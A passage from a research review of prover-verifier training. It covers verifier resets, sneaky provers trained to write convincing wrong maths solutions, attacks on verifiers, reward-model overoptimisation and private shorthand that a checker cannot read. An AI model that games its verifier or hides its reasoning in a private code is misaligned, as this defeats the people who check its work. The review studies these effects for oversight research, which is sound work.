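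Removing the co-adaptation loss from the speaker's objective altogether reduced generalisation by about 15 percentage points. A speaker benefits from adapting to its listener unless the listener has memorised the training set.

### A new listener after every update

Rita and colleagues then compared three ways to train the listener. The continuous listener trains alongside the speaker, as is usual in this field. The partial listener restarts from random weights after every speaker update and trains for a fixed number of steps before the next one. The early-stopping listener also restarts each time, but trains until its performance on a validation set stops improving.

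The generalisation score was the fraction of unseen objects' attributes that a new probe listener got right after training on the speaker's messages about the training objects. Guessing would score 0.10.

| Listener during training | Generalisation | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on new objects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Continuous | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Continuous, with the best regularisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
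| Early-stopping | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Partial, with the best number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

The number of steps mattered a great deal for the partial listener. With fewer than 50 steps, the pair did poorly even on the training objects. Between 50 and 250, it did well on both training and new objects. Beyond 250, performance on new objects collapsed, even though the listener still started from scratch after every speaker update. A reset therefore offers little protection if the new listener then trains long enough to overfit.

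The second row of the table supports the same point with a listener that is never reset. Rita and colleagues removed a normalisation layer from the listener's network and added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This alone produced more than three-quarters of the best improvement in generalisation, but less than half of the improvement in structure. Applying weight decay to the speaker had very little effect. Resets seem to work largely by keeping the listener from overfitting, and methods that take less compute can partly prevent it too.

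These results also make it unlikely that exploration fully explains Li and Bowling's findings. Rita and colleagues gave the speaker an entropy bonus of only 0.01, a tenth of Li and Bowling's, and still found a large effect. The comparison is rough because the two games score success on different scales.

Early stopping also improved generalisation on photographs. When the listener had to pick the right image from 1,000 and the players trained on about a hundredth of the usual data, it raised the score from 0.39 to 0.69 on celebrity faces and from 0.51 to 0.64 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. The gains in structure did not carry over, as topographic similarity hardly changed on either dataset. Rita and colleagues conclude that this measure fails to capture the structure of languages about images, so a higher value does not reliably show that a language has become easier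 to use.

### What a new listener finds easy

How easy a language is to learn depends on what the listener has to do with the message. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020) showed this with hand-written languages. Each object has two numbers between 1 and 31. For the numbers 5 and 3, a regular language sends "5 3", while a mixed language sends their difference and sum, "2 8", wrapping round at 31 where necessary.

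The listener learned faster when the language already contained the answer it had to report. When it had to report the original numbers, it needed 5.3 passes through the data to learn the regular language and 20.1 to learn the mixed one. When it had to report the difference and the sum, it needed 20.1 passes for the regular language and 5.5 for the mixed one.

This limits what resets can do for a prover. The verifier's task is to score correctness, so the easiest signal for a new verifier to learn is one that directly indicates the verdict. It may learn such a tell, like an ending that restates the question, from a few examples, long before it learns to check a division. By this reasoning, resets discourage elaborate private notation but not simple tells.

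In *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) questioned whether ease of teaching explains the effect of resets at all. Using Li and Bowling's code, they randomised some of the weights of both the speaker and the listener instead of replacing the listener. This produced languages with higher topographic similarity than either listener resets or no resets. They argue that forgetting erases the irregular parts of a language first and that retraining then strengthens the rest. Separately, they taught a speaker a language that was regular for half of the objects and scrambled for the other half. Disturbing the speaker's weights damaged the scrambled half more.

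Zhou and colleagues say that their method puts no pressure on the speaker to be easy to teach. That seems too strong, because a listener that has lost part of the code still has to relearn it. But their result shows that replacing the whole listener is not the best way to get a structured language, at least in this game.

Another of their experiments is relevant to how a model should be reset. They repeatedly randomised and froze most of the later layers of an image classifier, then retrained the early ones. Performance improved much more when the frozen layers had new random weights each time than when they had the same ones. Li and Bowling's listeners also started from new random weights, whereas a verifier reset to its original weights starts from the same ones every round. Results from an image classifier are weak evidence about two models that communicate, but the two kinds of reset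 are worth comparing.

The link between structure and learning speed has held up better. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports that new learners pick up more structured languages more easily, even if their architecture differs from that of the original players. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues used a test like Li and Bowling's on populations of 100 agents that took turns speaking and listening. A newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to learn the language of agents trained with no incentive to imitate one another, and fewer than 5,000 when that incentive was strongest. Agents with the stronger incentive were more likely to use the same symbol for the same scene, so the newcomer had fewer symbols to learn.

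No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Li and Bowling's comparison of reset schedules. In the nearest work, each generation of agents passes its language to the next. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) reports that this made languages more structured with little loss of accuracy. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with language models as the players. At first each signal named a whole object, but over the generations the signals developed reusable parts. That experiment used invented signals, so it doesn't show how resets would affect solutions written in ordinary language.

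### Learnable codes can still be private

After a reset, the speaker loses reward if its code is slow to learn, but not if it is arbitrary.

In Li and Bowling's game, there are 8! ways to assign symbols to colours, 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 ways to assign them to shapes, and two ways to order colour and shape. This gives more than 135 million perfectly regular languages, all with a topographic similarity of 1.0. Random initial weights don't systematically bias the listener towards any symbol, so on average it learns a language just as quickly if two symbols are swapped throughout. Resets therefore don't push separate training runs towards the same symbols.

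Li and Bowling published one language from each schedule. Both are structured, but only one of the 32 objects, the yellow triangle, has the same message in the two languages. The message "gd", for example, means a yellow star in one and a grey triangle in the other. A listener that had learned either language would misread nearly everything in the other.

The measurements in both papers would miss this problem because they involve training the new listener first. At Li and Bowling's batch size of 100, a test of 1,000 iterations gives the listener 100,000 rounds of practice with feedback. Rita and colleagues' probe listener learns from messages about thousands of objects before it is tested on a new one. Neither paper reports a cross-play score.

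A person reading a prover's solution gets no such lessons. Structure would help a reader who had a few examples. Someone who knew that "gd" is a yellow star and "hb" is a blue triangle could guess that "gb" is a yellow triangle. Without examples, a reader would understand the regular language no better than a scrambled one.

The argument about swapped symbols applies only to listeners that start with random weights. A listener already trained on a language would learn some codes faster than others, probably those closest to that language.

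## Retraining the verifier from its starting weights in each round

After a reset, a language-model verifier is back at weights already trained on a lot of human writing, so it should learn to follow ordinary written steps faster than an invented shorthand. Kirchner and colleagues reset the verifier in every round, but they also reset the prover, which changes what the resets can achieve.

### One round, step by step

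Kirchner and colleagues began with a public collection of grade-school maths problems and added 100,000 more that they generated with ChatGPT, so that a shortage of problems would not limit training. They split the problems randomly in half, training the verifier on solutions to one half and the prover on the other. The split keeps the verifier from memorising answers to the problems on which the prover is rewarded. If it had memorised them, it could score a solution from its last line alone.

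Both models had some light extra training on mathematical text, including human-written proofs. In each round, the verifier trains first. It learns by comparing a correct solution z⁺ with a wrong solution z⁻ to the same problem x. It gives each a score V, which can be any number, and training minimises

−log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻)) + λ × (average of V²)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that z⁺ is the correct solution. Suppose the verifier scores the $75 paint solution at 1.2 and the $100 solution at 0.2. The difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and the first term of the loss is 0.31. The term would be 0.69 if the scores were equal and 1.31 if they were swapped.

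Adding 10 to every score for the same problem would leave the first term unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between scores. The λ term keeps the scores centred on zero. Kirchner and colleagues also tried the more common cross-entropy loss, which is computed for each solution separately, and found that training went similarly.

In round 0, the verifier trains only on solutions from the starting model, prompted with a few worked examples, because no trained prover exists yet. In later rounds, solutions from the trained provers replace some of these. Each earlier round contributes an equal share, and half of each prover's solutions are correct. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stay constant, so later verifiers train on more varied solutions but not for longer.

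The verifier's weights then stay fixed while the prover trains. For each problem, the prover takes the helpful or sneaky role at random, writes a batch of solutions and receives the signed relative reward. The proximal policy optimisation algorithm adjusts the prover in small steps to make well-rewarded solutions more likely. A small penalty discourages text that is very improbable under the starting model.

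In the main run, a round ends when the verifier scores the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. In some other experiments, Kirchner and colleagues instead trained the prover for a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps and noticed no qualitative difference.

Both roles become steadily more convincing during a round. The helpful prover's accuracy also rises for most of the round but drops towards the end, perhaps because the two roles share one set of weights and the sneaky role is learning to get answers wrong. The stopping rule therefore tends to end a round after the helpful prover's accuracy has peaked.

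After each round, the new prover's solutions are added to the verifier's training data. Both models are then reset to their starting weights, so only the data carry over to the next round.

### What a reset erases and what it leaves

In this procedure, each prover begins from the starting weights and trains against a single fixed verifier, whereas the speaker in Li and Bowling's signalling game had to teach 50 listeners in a row. If the prover invents a shorthand, it never has to teach it to a new verifier, so the pressure towards codes that are quick to learn is missing, or at least much weaker.

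The resets also work against private conventions by separating each prover from the verifier that could learn its notation. A prover trains while the verifier's weights are fixed, so if it develops a shorthand such as "1150 G3 H75" for the paint problem, the verifier cannot learn to read it during that phase. The next verifier may learn it from stored solutions, but by then the prover has been reset to its starting weights and would have to discover the shorthand again. If the prover kept its weights, it would next train against a verifier that had just learned its shorthand, and the two could build on it round after round. The resets should therefore make elaborate notation less likely, though this is an inference from the procedure and nobody has measured it.

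A reset does not remove biases already in the starting weights. If the starting verifier gives slightly too much credit to confident wording, every new verifier begins with that bias and keeps it unless the training data correct it. Each new prover also starts from the same weights as the last one and can find the bias in the same way.

A superficial cue that identifies the sneaky prover can also survive in the stored solutions. Suppose the first-round sneaky prover often wrote "100 dollars" as its answer where the helpful prover wrote "75". Later verifiers train partly on those solutions, so each can relearn to give lower scores to answers with units, even though the reset erased that habit. This is a practical concern because the two roles were easy to tell apart by the end of the first round, and solutions from that round stay in the training mixture.

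Kirchner and colleagues varied the starting point once, by repeating the training with models that had not had the extra mathematical training. The same general pattern appeared, so it does not depend on that extra training, although a different model family would be a stronger test.

### How hard the verifiers became to fool

In the main run, the sneaky prover needed more training steps in each successive round to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. This could mean that the verifiers were improving, or only that the helpful role was holding back the sneaky one because the two shared weights. To find out, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that had only the sneaky role and set them against the verifiers from five rounds.

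The three kinds of attacker differed in their reward. The first trained with the signed relative reward, as in the main run, and the second with the correctness-gated reward. Either of these succeeded when 95% of its solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as that round's correct helpful solutions. The third trained on the verifier's score alone and succeeded when its accuracy fell below 20%.

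All three attackers generally took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds. Larger verifiers, as measured by pretraining compute, were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attacker could fool it within 8,000 steps after round 0. When it had a thousandth, the signed relative and score-only attackers could still fool it until round 4.

The result for the hundredth-size verifiers is more convincing than the result for the thousandth-size ones. Kirchner and colleagues chose the proportions of the data mixture by checking whether a thousandth-size verifier became more robust from round to round, so a rise in robustness at that size partly results from the tuning. They then used the same proportions for the other sizes.

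The attacks were also limited to 8,000 steps, so a verifier that withstood them might fail against a longer attack. Kirchner and colleagues say their attacks are far from complete and interpret the step counts as a sign that fooling a later verifier takes more computing power. Like Anil and colleagues' test with frozen verifiers, the attacks measure only soundness, so they would not reveal a private notation used in honest proofs.

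Another test measured how well a verifier picks out correct solutions. Kirchner and colleagues drew up to 2,560 solutions per test problem from the helpful prover at the end of each round. They formed sets of n solutions, half correct and half wrong, and recorded how often the solution with the highest verifier score was correct. Guessing would succeed half the time for any n. Larger sets are harder for a verifier with blind spots because they are more likely to include a wrong solution that it scores very highly.

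This best-of-n accuracy rose over the rounds. Because the sets were balanced, the rise cannot come simply from the helpful prover getting more answers right. But each verifier judged solutions from the prover of its own round, so this is a self-play score and could rise because the two had adapted to each other. Testing each verifier on solutions from another round's prover, with which it never trained, would help rule this out.

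### Rewarding only the verifier's approval

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version of the training without helpful and sneaky roles, which they called iterative goodharting. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The prover's only reward is the verifier's score. At first this can make the prover more accurate, because correct solutions tend to score well. Eventually the prover finds wrong solutions that score even better, and its accuracy collapses.

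Each round continues until average accuracy over the last 80 steps falls below 20%. Kirchner and colleagues then collect equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from checkpoints throughout the round and add them to the next verifier's training data. The prover thus unintentionally supplies the kind of wrong solutions that a sneaky prover would write.

The collapse generally took longer to appear in later rounds, so the verifiers became harder to exploit. Verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute gained most, while the verifier with 0.1% lost some of its gains in later rounds. Best-of-n accuracy rose here too. Robustness against attackers trained with the other two rewards increased only in some cases, which suggests that the verifiers had partly learned the particular errors this kind of training produces.

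This variant changes the prover's reward and how the researchers collect solutions, but it apparently keeps the resets. Kirchner and colleagues found no clear evidence that its solutions became easier for people to judge, although the pilot study behind that finding had design flaws. If the finding holds, resetting the verifier and giving it new examples of its predecessors' errors can make it more robust without making the prover's solutions more legible. The helpful and sneaky roles would then contribute to legibility in a way that resets cannot.

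### Verifiers that are too small or too large

The main training behaved similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. In one example from Kirchner and colleagues, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The prover's solution repeats phrases about introducing useful notation, turns the ages into sums of money and gives an answer of 385 dollars.

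A verifier this small may be unable to check the arithmetic. Resetting it lets it learn again but doesn't add capacity, so each new verifier would have to rely on surface features.

Training also failed when the verifier had as much compute as the prover. The provers became accurate, but their solutions were hard to read, and the verifiers did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. If so, resets offer little protection here, because each reset restores the starting weights that make the verifier resemble the prover.

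The researchers tuned the data mixture only for the thousandth-size verifier, so they could not rule out that the very small and very large ones would have succeeded with better settings.

### A solver that keeps its skills

Resetting the prover erases its mathematical progress along with its quirks. Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this loss in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, although they designed their method to reduce the legibility tax. This tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write checkable solutions instead of only to get answers right.

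They split the prover's work between two models. A solver trains only for correct answers, and its weights then stay fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it also receives the true answer and has to argue for a different one. Without the true answer, it would have to solve the problem itself to be sure of arguing for a wrong one.

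This division also changes the definition of completeness. Kim and Lee drop the requirement that every solution be correct, because even a good solver gets some problems wrong and a translator cannot be expected to fix them. They require only that the verifier accept the translator's solution when it is correct.

If the solver was right, the faithful translator's reward for a translation with an above-average verifier score grows with that score, but if the solver was wrong, an above-average score counts against the translator. Kim and Lee's theorem that every verifier-first equilibrium is faithful, complete and sound assumes instead that a more convincing faithful translation always earns more. The reward used in practice therefore departs from the theory, as Kirchner and colleagues' signed relative reward also does.

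The translator and the verifier both return to their starting weights in every round, while stored translations accumulate as training data for the verifier. Kim and Lee draw the data from round i in proportion to 2^i, so a verifier that trains on rounds 0, 1 and 2 takes 1/7 of its data from round 0, 2/7 from round 1 and 4/7 from round 2. By round 8, more than half of the data come from the latest translator and 1/511 from the starting model.

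This weighting quickly reduces the share of the data that contains an old tell, but it also reduces the share that shows old tricks. Since each sneaky translator starts from the same weights, it may well rediscover a trick from an early round that is now rare in the current verifier's training data. Kim and Lee did not compare their weighting with equal shares.

The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The following accuracies are on 1,024 test problems.

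| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the test problems, so its accuracy was bound to be close to the solver's. The figure for the ordinary game is harder to interpret because Kim and Lee changed several parts of Kirchner and colleagues' method, including the models, the prompts, the verifier's loss and the reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also stopped the ordinary game at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, but ran their own game for eight rounds. They point out that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of the gap.

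The resets are another possible cause. The ordinary prover restarted each round from a model with 9.6% accuracy and had to relearn the mathematics before the stopping rule ended the round. The solver trained once and kept what it had learned. No experiment has separated this effect from the others.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations. They observe that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples shows that this is not enough to make a solution easy to check. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, for a total of 168. The faithful translator in round 8 works out that today's number is 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without adding 42 and 126. The starting model's translation is wordy but includes the addition.

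The sneaky translation from the same round has almost the same working and gives the answer as "126 books". To judge these two solutions properly, a verifier has to detect that the answer should be a total and do the missing addition. It could also distinguish them by the word "books" or by their different opening sentences. A single pair of examples can't show which it does, but both translations go into the data for later verifiers.

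### Restarting compared with continuing

Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee appear to have compared training with and without the verifier's reset, so its contribution is unknown from their work. Kirchner and colleagues' appendices report runs that vary the reward, the size of the verifier and the preparation of the starting model. Kim and Lee's appendices describe their settings and their rerun of the ordinary game. The verifier does not keep its weights from one round to the next in any of these runs.

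Every verifier starts from the same weights and gets the same amount of training, so a verifier from round 4 can differ from one from round 1 only because of its data and the randomness of training. The rise in robustness across rounds is therefore evidence that training on solutions from earlier provers helps. The reset can't explain the rise, because it was the same in every round.

A fair test would train two verifiers on the same stored solutions, one from its starting weights and one from its weights at the end of the previous round. It is hard to predict which would check solutions better, because the second would have had more training in total but might also become too specialised, like the listeners that Rita and colleagues trained for too long.

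The closest controlled evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's preferences and a language model, called the policy, trains to score well on it. The reward model is like the verifier and the policy is like the prover, though nobody instructs the policy to be sneaky. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four iterations in which they collected preferences between the current policy's responses, trained a reward model and then trained a policy against it. A seven-billion-parameter model stood in for the human raters, and its score, the gold reward, showed whether the policy was really improving.

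Wolf and colleagues restarted the reward model from the same base model in every iteration, so their experiments don't show how this compares with continuing from the previous iteration's weights. They did vary the policy's starting point in each iteration, using its original weights, its latest weights, or a blend of its latest weights and those it had started the previous iteration with.

Restarting from the original weights was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from its latest weights learned to exploit the reward model and did not recover. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth iterations, even though its reward model was trained on new data. Policies that restarted improved every time with the same method of choosing data. Blending gave steady gains on average, but it could not correct the runs in which the policy exploited the reward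 model most.

This is fairly direct evidence for resetting the prover. A policy that has settled into exploiting an old judge can be hard to retrain, even against a better judge. Part of the benefit may come simply from limiting how far the policy drifts. In each iteration, a penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from its starting point. A policy that continued from the previous iteration got a new starting point each time, so it could drift much further in total. Wolf and colleagues also note that restarting limits what a policy can gain from longer training.

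Their best reward models were trained on all the preferences from every iteration. Training on a sample from all iterations, the same size as one iteration's data, did only slightly better than training on the newest data alone. Old data therefore seem to have helped mostly by increasing the total amount. Kirchner and colleagues kept the total size of their mixtures constant, which made their verifiers easier to compare but may have made them less robust.

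Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models and training the policy on the average of their scores. With reward models of 70 million parameters, this did not clearly improve on using only the newest one. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score came close to the result from combining all the data by the fourth iteration. Old reward models may therefore be worth keeping once they are large enough.

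Every approach that restarted the policy avoided the collapse seen in the first iteration, when the gold reward fell below zero as the policy moved far from its starting point. Most of the improvement came within three iterations, and some exploitation remained after four. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the human raters were simulated, so the results may not hold for models like those of Kirchner and colleagues.

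### Refreshing a judge with correct labels

A verifier can also improve between rounds without returning to its starting weights. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared a frozen judge with one refreshed during an attack. The task was to find a hidden program made of four simple operations, such as adding 1 or squaring. A candidate's true reward was the fraction of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. Without running the programs, the judge estimated this reward from their length and from how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations appeared.

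The attacker was a search procedure that changed a program step by step to raise the judge's estimate. Against the frozen judge, it reached a true reward of 0.178. To refresh the judge, Reddy M and Karmakar ran up to 25 recently visited programs after every 25 steps, recorded their true rewards and refitted the judge. Against this refreshed judge, the attacker reached 0.297. The same search reached 0.869 with a sound verifier, which scored programs by running them. Refreshing closed about a sixth of the gap in true reward between the frozen judge and the sound verifier.

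Reddy M and Karmakar then tried to replicate the result on a larger scale, with ten operations, 100 tasks and criteria fixed in advance. The same attack showed no benefit. They traced this to a fault in the search procedure, which kept comparing new programs with the score its current program had received before the judge was refitted. Correcting the fault restored the benefit, but they did that analysis after seeing the first result. Another attacker, designed to move away from programs that the judge had learned about, reached 0.279 against the refreshed judge and 0.206 against the frozen one, which supports the original finding.

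They also trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters to write Python programs, again with a judge that did not run them.

| Experiment | Frozen judge | Refreshed judge | Programs run and tested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small search, 40 tasks | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.869 |
| Larger search, as planned | 0.211 | 0.207 | 0.59 to 0.68 across attacks |
| Larger search, fault corrected | 0.211 | 0.282 | 0.59 to 0.68 across attacks |
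| Language model, one run | 0.063 | 0.397 | 0.460 |

With the frozen judge, the language model's true reward rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063, while the judge's estimates kept rising. By the end, the model was writing fragments of about 17 tokens. Refitting the judge every 25 steps on a tenth of the model's recent programs prevented most of this collapse without resetting the model's weights. But each kind of reward was tested in only one run, and the judge was weak, which makes the benefit of refitting look larger than it might otherwise be.

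None of these experiments can show whether a verifier should restart, because the judges were ridge regressions, a simple statistical model with exactly one best fit for any set of data. Refitting such a model gives the same result whatever its previous weights were, so the gains in the table come from new labels, not from restarting. Training a neural network can lead to many different final weights, and the starting weights can affect which ones it reaches.

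The source of the labels also affected the final true reward. In the language-model experiment, the reward was 0.397 when the refreshed judge learned from test results and 0.288 when it learned from another language model's ratings of the programs. Those ratings differed from the test results by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers get their labels from known answers, so on problems without known answers, a verifier retrained from its starting weights in each round could learn the errors of whatever model supplied its labels.

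## Training with many partners in games and signalling experiments

Even with resets, the prover trains against one verifier at a time and can overfit its solutions to that verifier. Researchers who train game-playing agents have tried to prevent this kind of overfitting by giving an agent many partners at once. In their experiments, adding partners often helped less than making the partners differ in the right way or stopping them from adapting to the agent.

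### A pool of frozen partners

Much of this work uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced it as a test because agents that train together may settle on strategies that a person cannot follow. Agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but far worse when paired with a model of a human player.

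Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a version in which the cooks put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Both get the same reward for each delivery. In a ring-shaped kitchen, either direction works as a convention, but the cooks block each other if one walks clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

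Their training method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. In the first, 32 agents train separately, each by playing with copies of itself. They differ only in random seed, but this is enough that some settle on clockwise and others on anticlockwise. The researchers save three versions, or checkpoints, of each agent: one untrained, one that earns about half the final reward, and one fully trained. This gives a pool of 96 partners.

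In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners drawn at random from the pool. The partners' weights stay fixed, so the agent has to adapt to their behaviour.

Strouse and colleagues compared this agent with three others. One trained only with itself, one came from a population of 32 agents that trained together in random pairs, and one trained with a model that imitated human players. The test partners were a second human-imitation model, 60 self-play agents that varied in seed, architecture and amount of training, and five untrained agents. The Fictitious Co-Play agent made the most deliveries with all three groups. With the second human-imitation model, it made more than even the agent that had trained with the first.

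The researchers then varied the pool. The table gives the average deliveries per game.

| Partners in the training pool | With human-imitation model | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained only, one architecture | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, four architectures | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three checkpoints, one architecture | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
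| All three checkpoints, four architectures | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Including less skilled partners made the largest difference. Varying the architecture helped when every partner was fully trained, but made no further difference once the pool contained earlier checkpoints. The number of agents mattered less than their range of skill. Training with four agents and their checkpoints, 12 partners in all, led to 8.4 deliveries with the human-imitation model, compared with 4.7 after training with 32 fully trained agents. Performance rose with the size of the pool up to about 32 agents and then levelled off.

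Two of the three test groups closely resemble the training pool, and Strouse and colleagues chose the pool size from results with the human-imitation model. The strongest evidence is therefore their study with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with any of the other three agents. People also preferred it as a partner, although only narrowly over the agent trained on human data (p = 0.047). Leaving out the earlier checkpoints again lowered the score sharply.

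The agents' habits help explain the result. In kitchens with two pots, people used both about equally, and so did the Fictitious Co-Play agent. The other agents strongly favoured one pot. Favouring one pot works with a partner who has learned to expect it, but less well with a new partner.

### When different seeds produce similar partners

A new seed changes how an agent chooses between equally good strategies, but doesn't lead it to strategies that earn less, even if a person might prefer them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) illustrates this with a kitchen in which tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Self-play agents all make onion soup, so the pool contains only onion-soup partners, however many seeds are used. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it. Likewise, new seeds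 don't lead self-play agents to choose the 0.9 lever in the lever game.

Partners can also become alike because they train alongside the agent. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied a design in which the partners and a common partner, BR (for "best response"), all train together. Their method, TrajeDi, adds a reward for differences between the partners. For partners π₁ to πₙ, training maximises

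Σᵢ [J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)] + J(BR, BR) + α · JSD(π₁, …, πₙ)

J is the expected payoff of a pair. The sum rewards each partner for playing well with BR and with itself, and the next term rewards BR for playing well with itself. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the partners' behaviour differs, and α sets the weight of this difference. In its simplest form,

JSD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ|πᵢ) log(πᵢ(τ) / π̄(τ))

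Here τ is a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one game, and P(τ|πᵢ) is its probability when πᵢ plays. πᵢ(τ) is the probability that πᵢ chooses all the actions in τ, and π̄(τ) is the average of this probability over the partners. If two partners always walk clockwise, each matches the average and the divergence is zero. If one always walks clockwise and the other always anticlockwise, each takes its own route with probability 1, but the average probability of that route is 0.5, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.693.

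If TrajeDi compared only whole trajectories, two partners that differ in a single unimportant action would receive the full 0.693, because they never produce the same trajectory. TrajeDi therefore includes a setting, γ, for how much of the game to compare at once. At γ = 1 it compares whole trajectories, as in the formula above, and at γ = 0 it compares one action at a time.

Lupu and colleagues first tested the method on a game in which one player picks a row and the other a column from a ten-by-ten table of payoffs. The first column pays 1 with either of the first two rows. Eight other cells also pay 1, each in its own row and column. Two partners can therefore behave differently and both succeed with the same BR only if one picks the first row, the other picks the second, and everyone uses the first column. The reward for diversity pushes training towards this solution.

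The researchers trained 50 populations of two partners with the diversity reward, 50 without it, and 50 single agents. All reached the best possible score in self-play. The BR agents trained with the diversity reward scored as well in cross-play as in self-play. The populations trained without it and the single agents did only slightly better than chance in cross-play, with no significant difference between the two groups.

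TrajeDi worked here because the table contains a solution that suits two different partners, but the lever game has no such solution. The objective for two partners is 4.5 if everyone chooses the 0.9 lever and 5 if everyone chooses the same 1.0 lever. The diversity term is zero in both cases, so whatever the value of α, TrajeDi would not favour the 0.9 lever, which is the one strangers can agree on.

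For Hanabi, the poster by Lupu and colleagues gives the following scores out of 25. All the agents build on Hu and colleagues' other-play.

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other-play agents trained individually | 24.24 | 23.65 |
| Common partner for a pool of other-play agents | 24.17 | 23.66 |
| Common partner for a pool with TrajeDi | 24.22 | 24.09 |

Again, the pool alone brought no improvement. TrajeDi reduced the gap between self-play and cross-play from 0.59 to 0.13, but the gap was already small. The cross-play partners came from separate runs of the same method, so the scores don't show how the agents would play with people.

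### Diversity that does not help

Later experiments cast doubt on whether a more diverse pool reliably produces a better partner. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, generated what they describe as the most behaviourally diverse population yet in Overcooked, but the agent trained with it coordinated worse with new partners. None of the several diversity measures they tried was a good indicator of how well an agent would do with new partners.

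*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) compared two diversity terms within another population method, one based on single actions and the other on trajectories, as in TrajeDi. The two versions performed similarly, and the paper concludes that the diversity term had little effect. Because both versions included such a term, the comparison is better evidence about which measure to use than about whether to reward diversity.

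Another approach counts two conventions as different only if agents that use them score badly together, so small differences in route earn no reward. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used this idea in a method called CoMeDi. In its Overcooked study with people, only the CoMeDi agent scored above 3.25, the average participants reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

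This measure has a weakness, because an agent could score badly with strangers by sabotaging them. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, count an absence of sabotage among the signs of a reasonable strategy. They report that existing methods failed to produce teams that were diverse, strong and reasonable at the same time. A verifier population could fail similarly, since verifiers chosen only for their disagreement may include some that disagree because they are bad at checking.

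### Why extra listeners may add nothing

Signalling games are closer to prover-verifier training, because a listener must judge a message without watching the speaker act. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) trained populations of up to 20 speakers and 20 listeners, paired at random for each game, in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*. The listener had to reconstruct an object with four attributes, each with four possible values, from a message of up to ten symbols. Larger populations did not develop more structured languages. Their speakers agreed slightly less with one another and used less consistent messages for the same object.

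Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, offer an explanation. They call the players senders and receivers. In ordinary population training, each receiver learns from every sender it hears. If it learns perfectly, the probability it gives to object x after message m is

ρ\*(x|m) = p(x) π̄(m|x) / Σ_y p(y) π̄(m|y)

where p(x) is how common the object is and π̄(m|x) is how often the receiver's senders use m for x, averaged over those senders. The receiver thus becomes an ideal reader of the group's combined usage. If all the receivers hear all the senders, they all become the same ideal reader. Twenty receivers then put no more pressure on the senders than one does.

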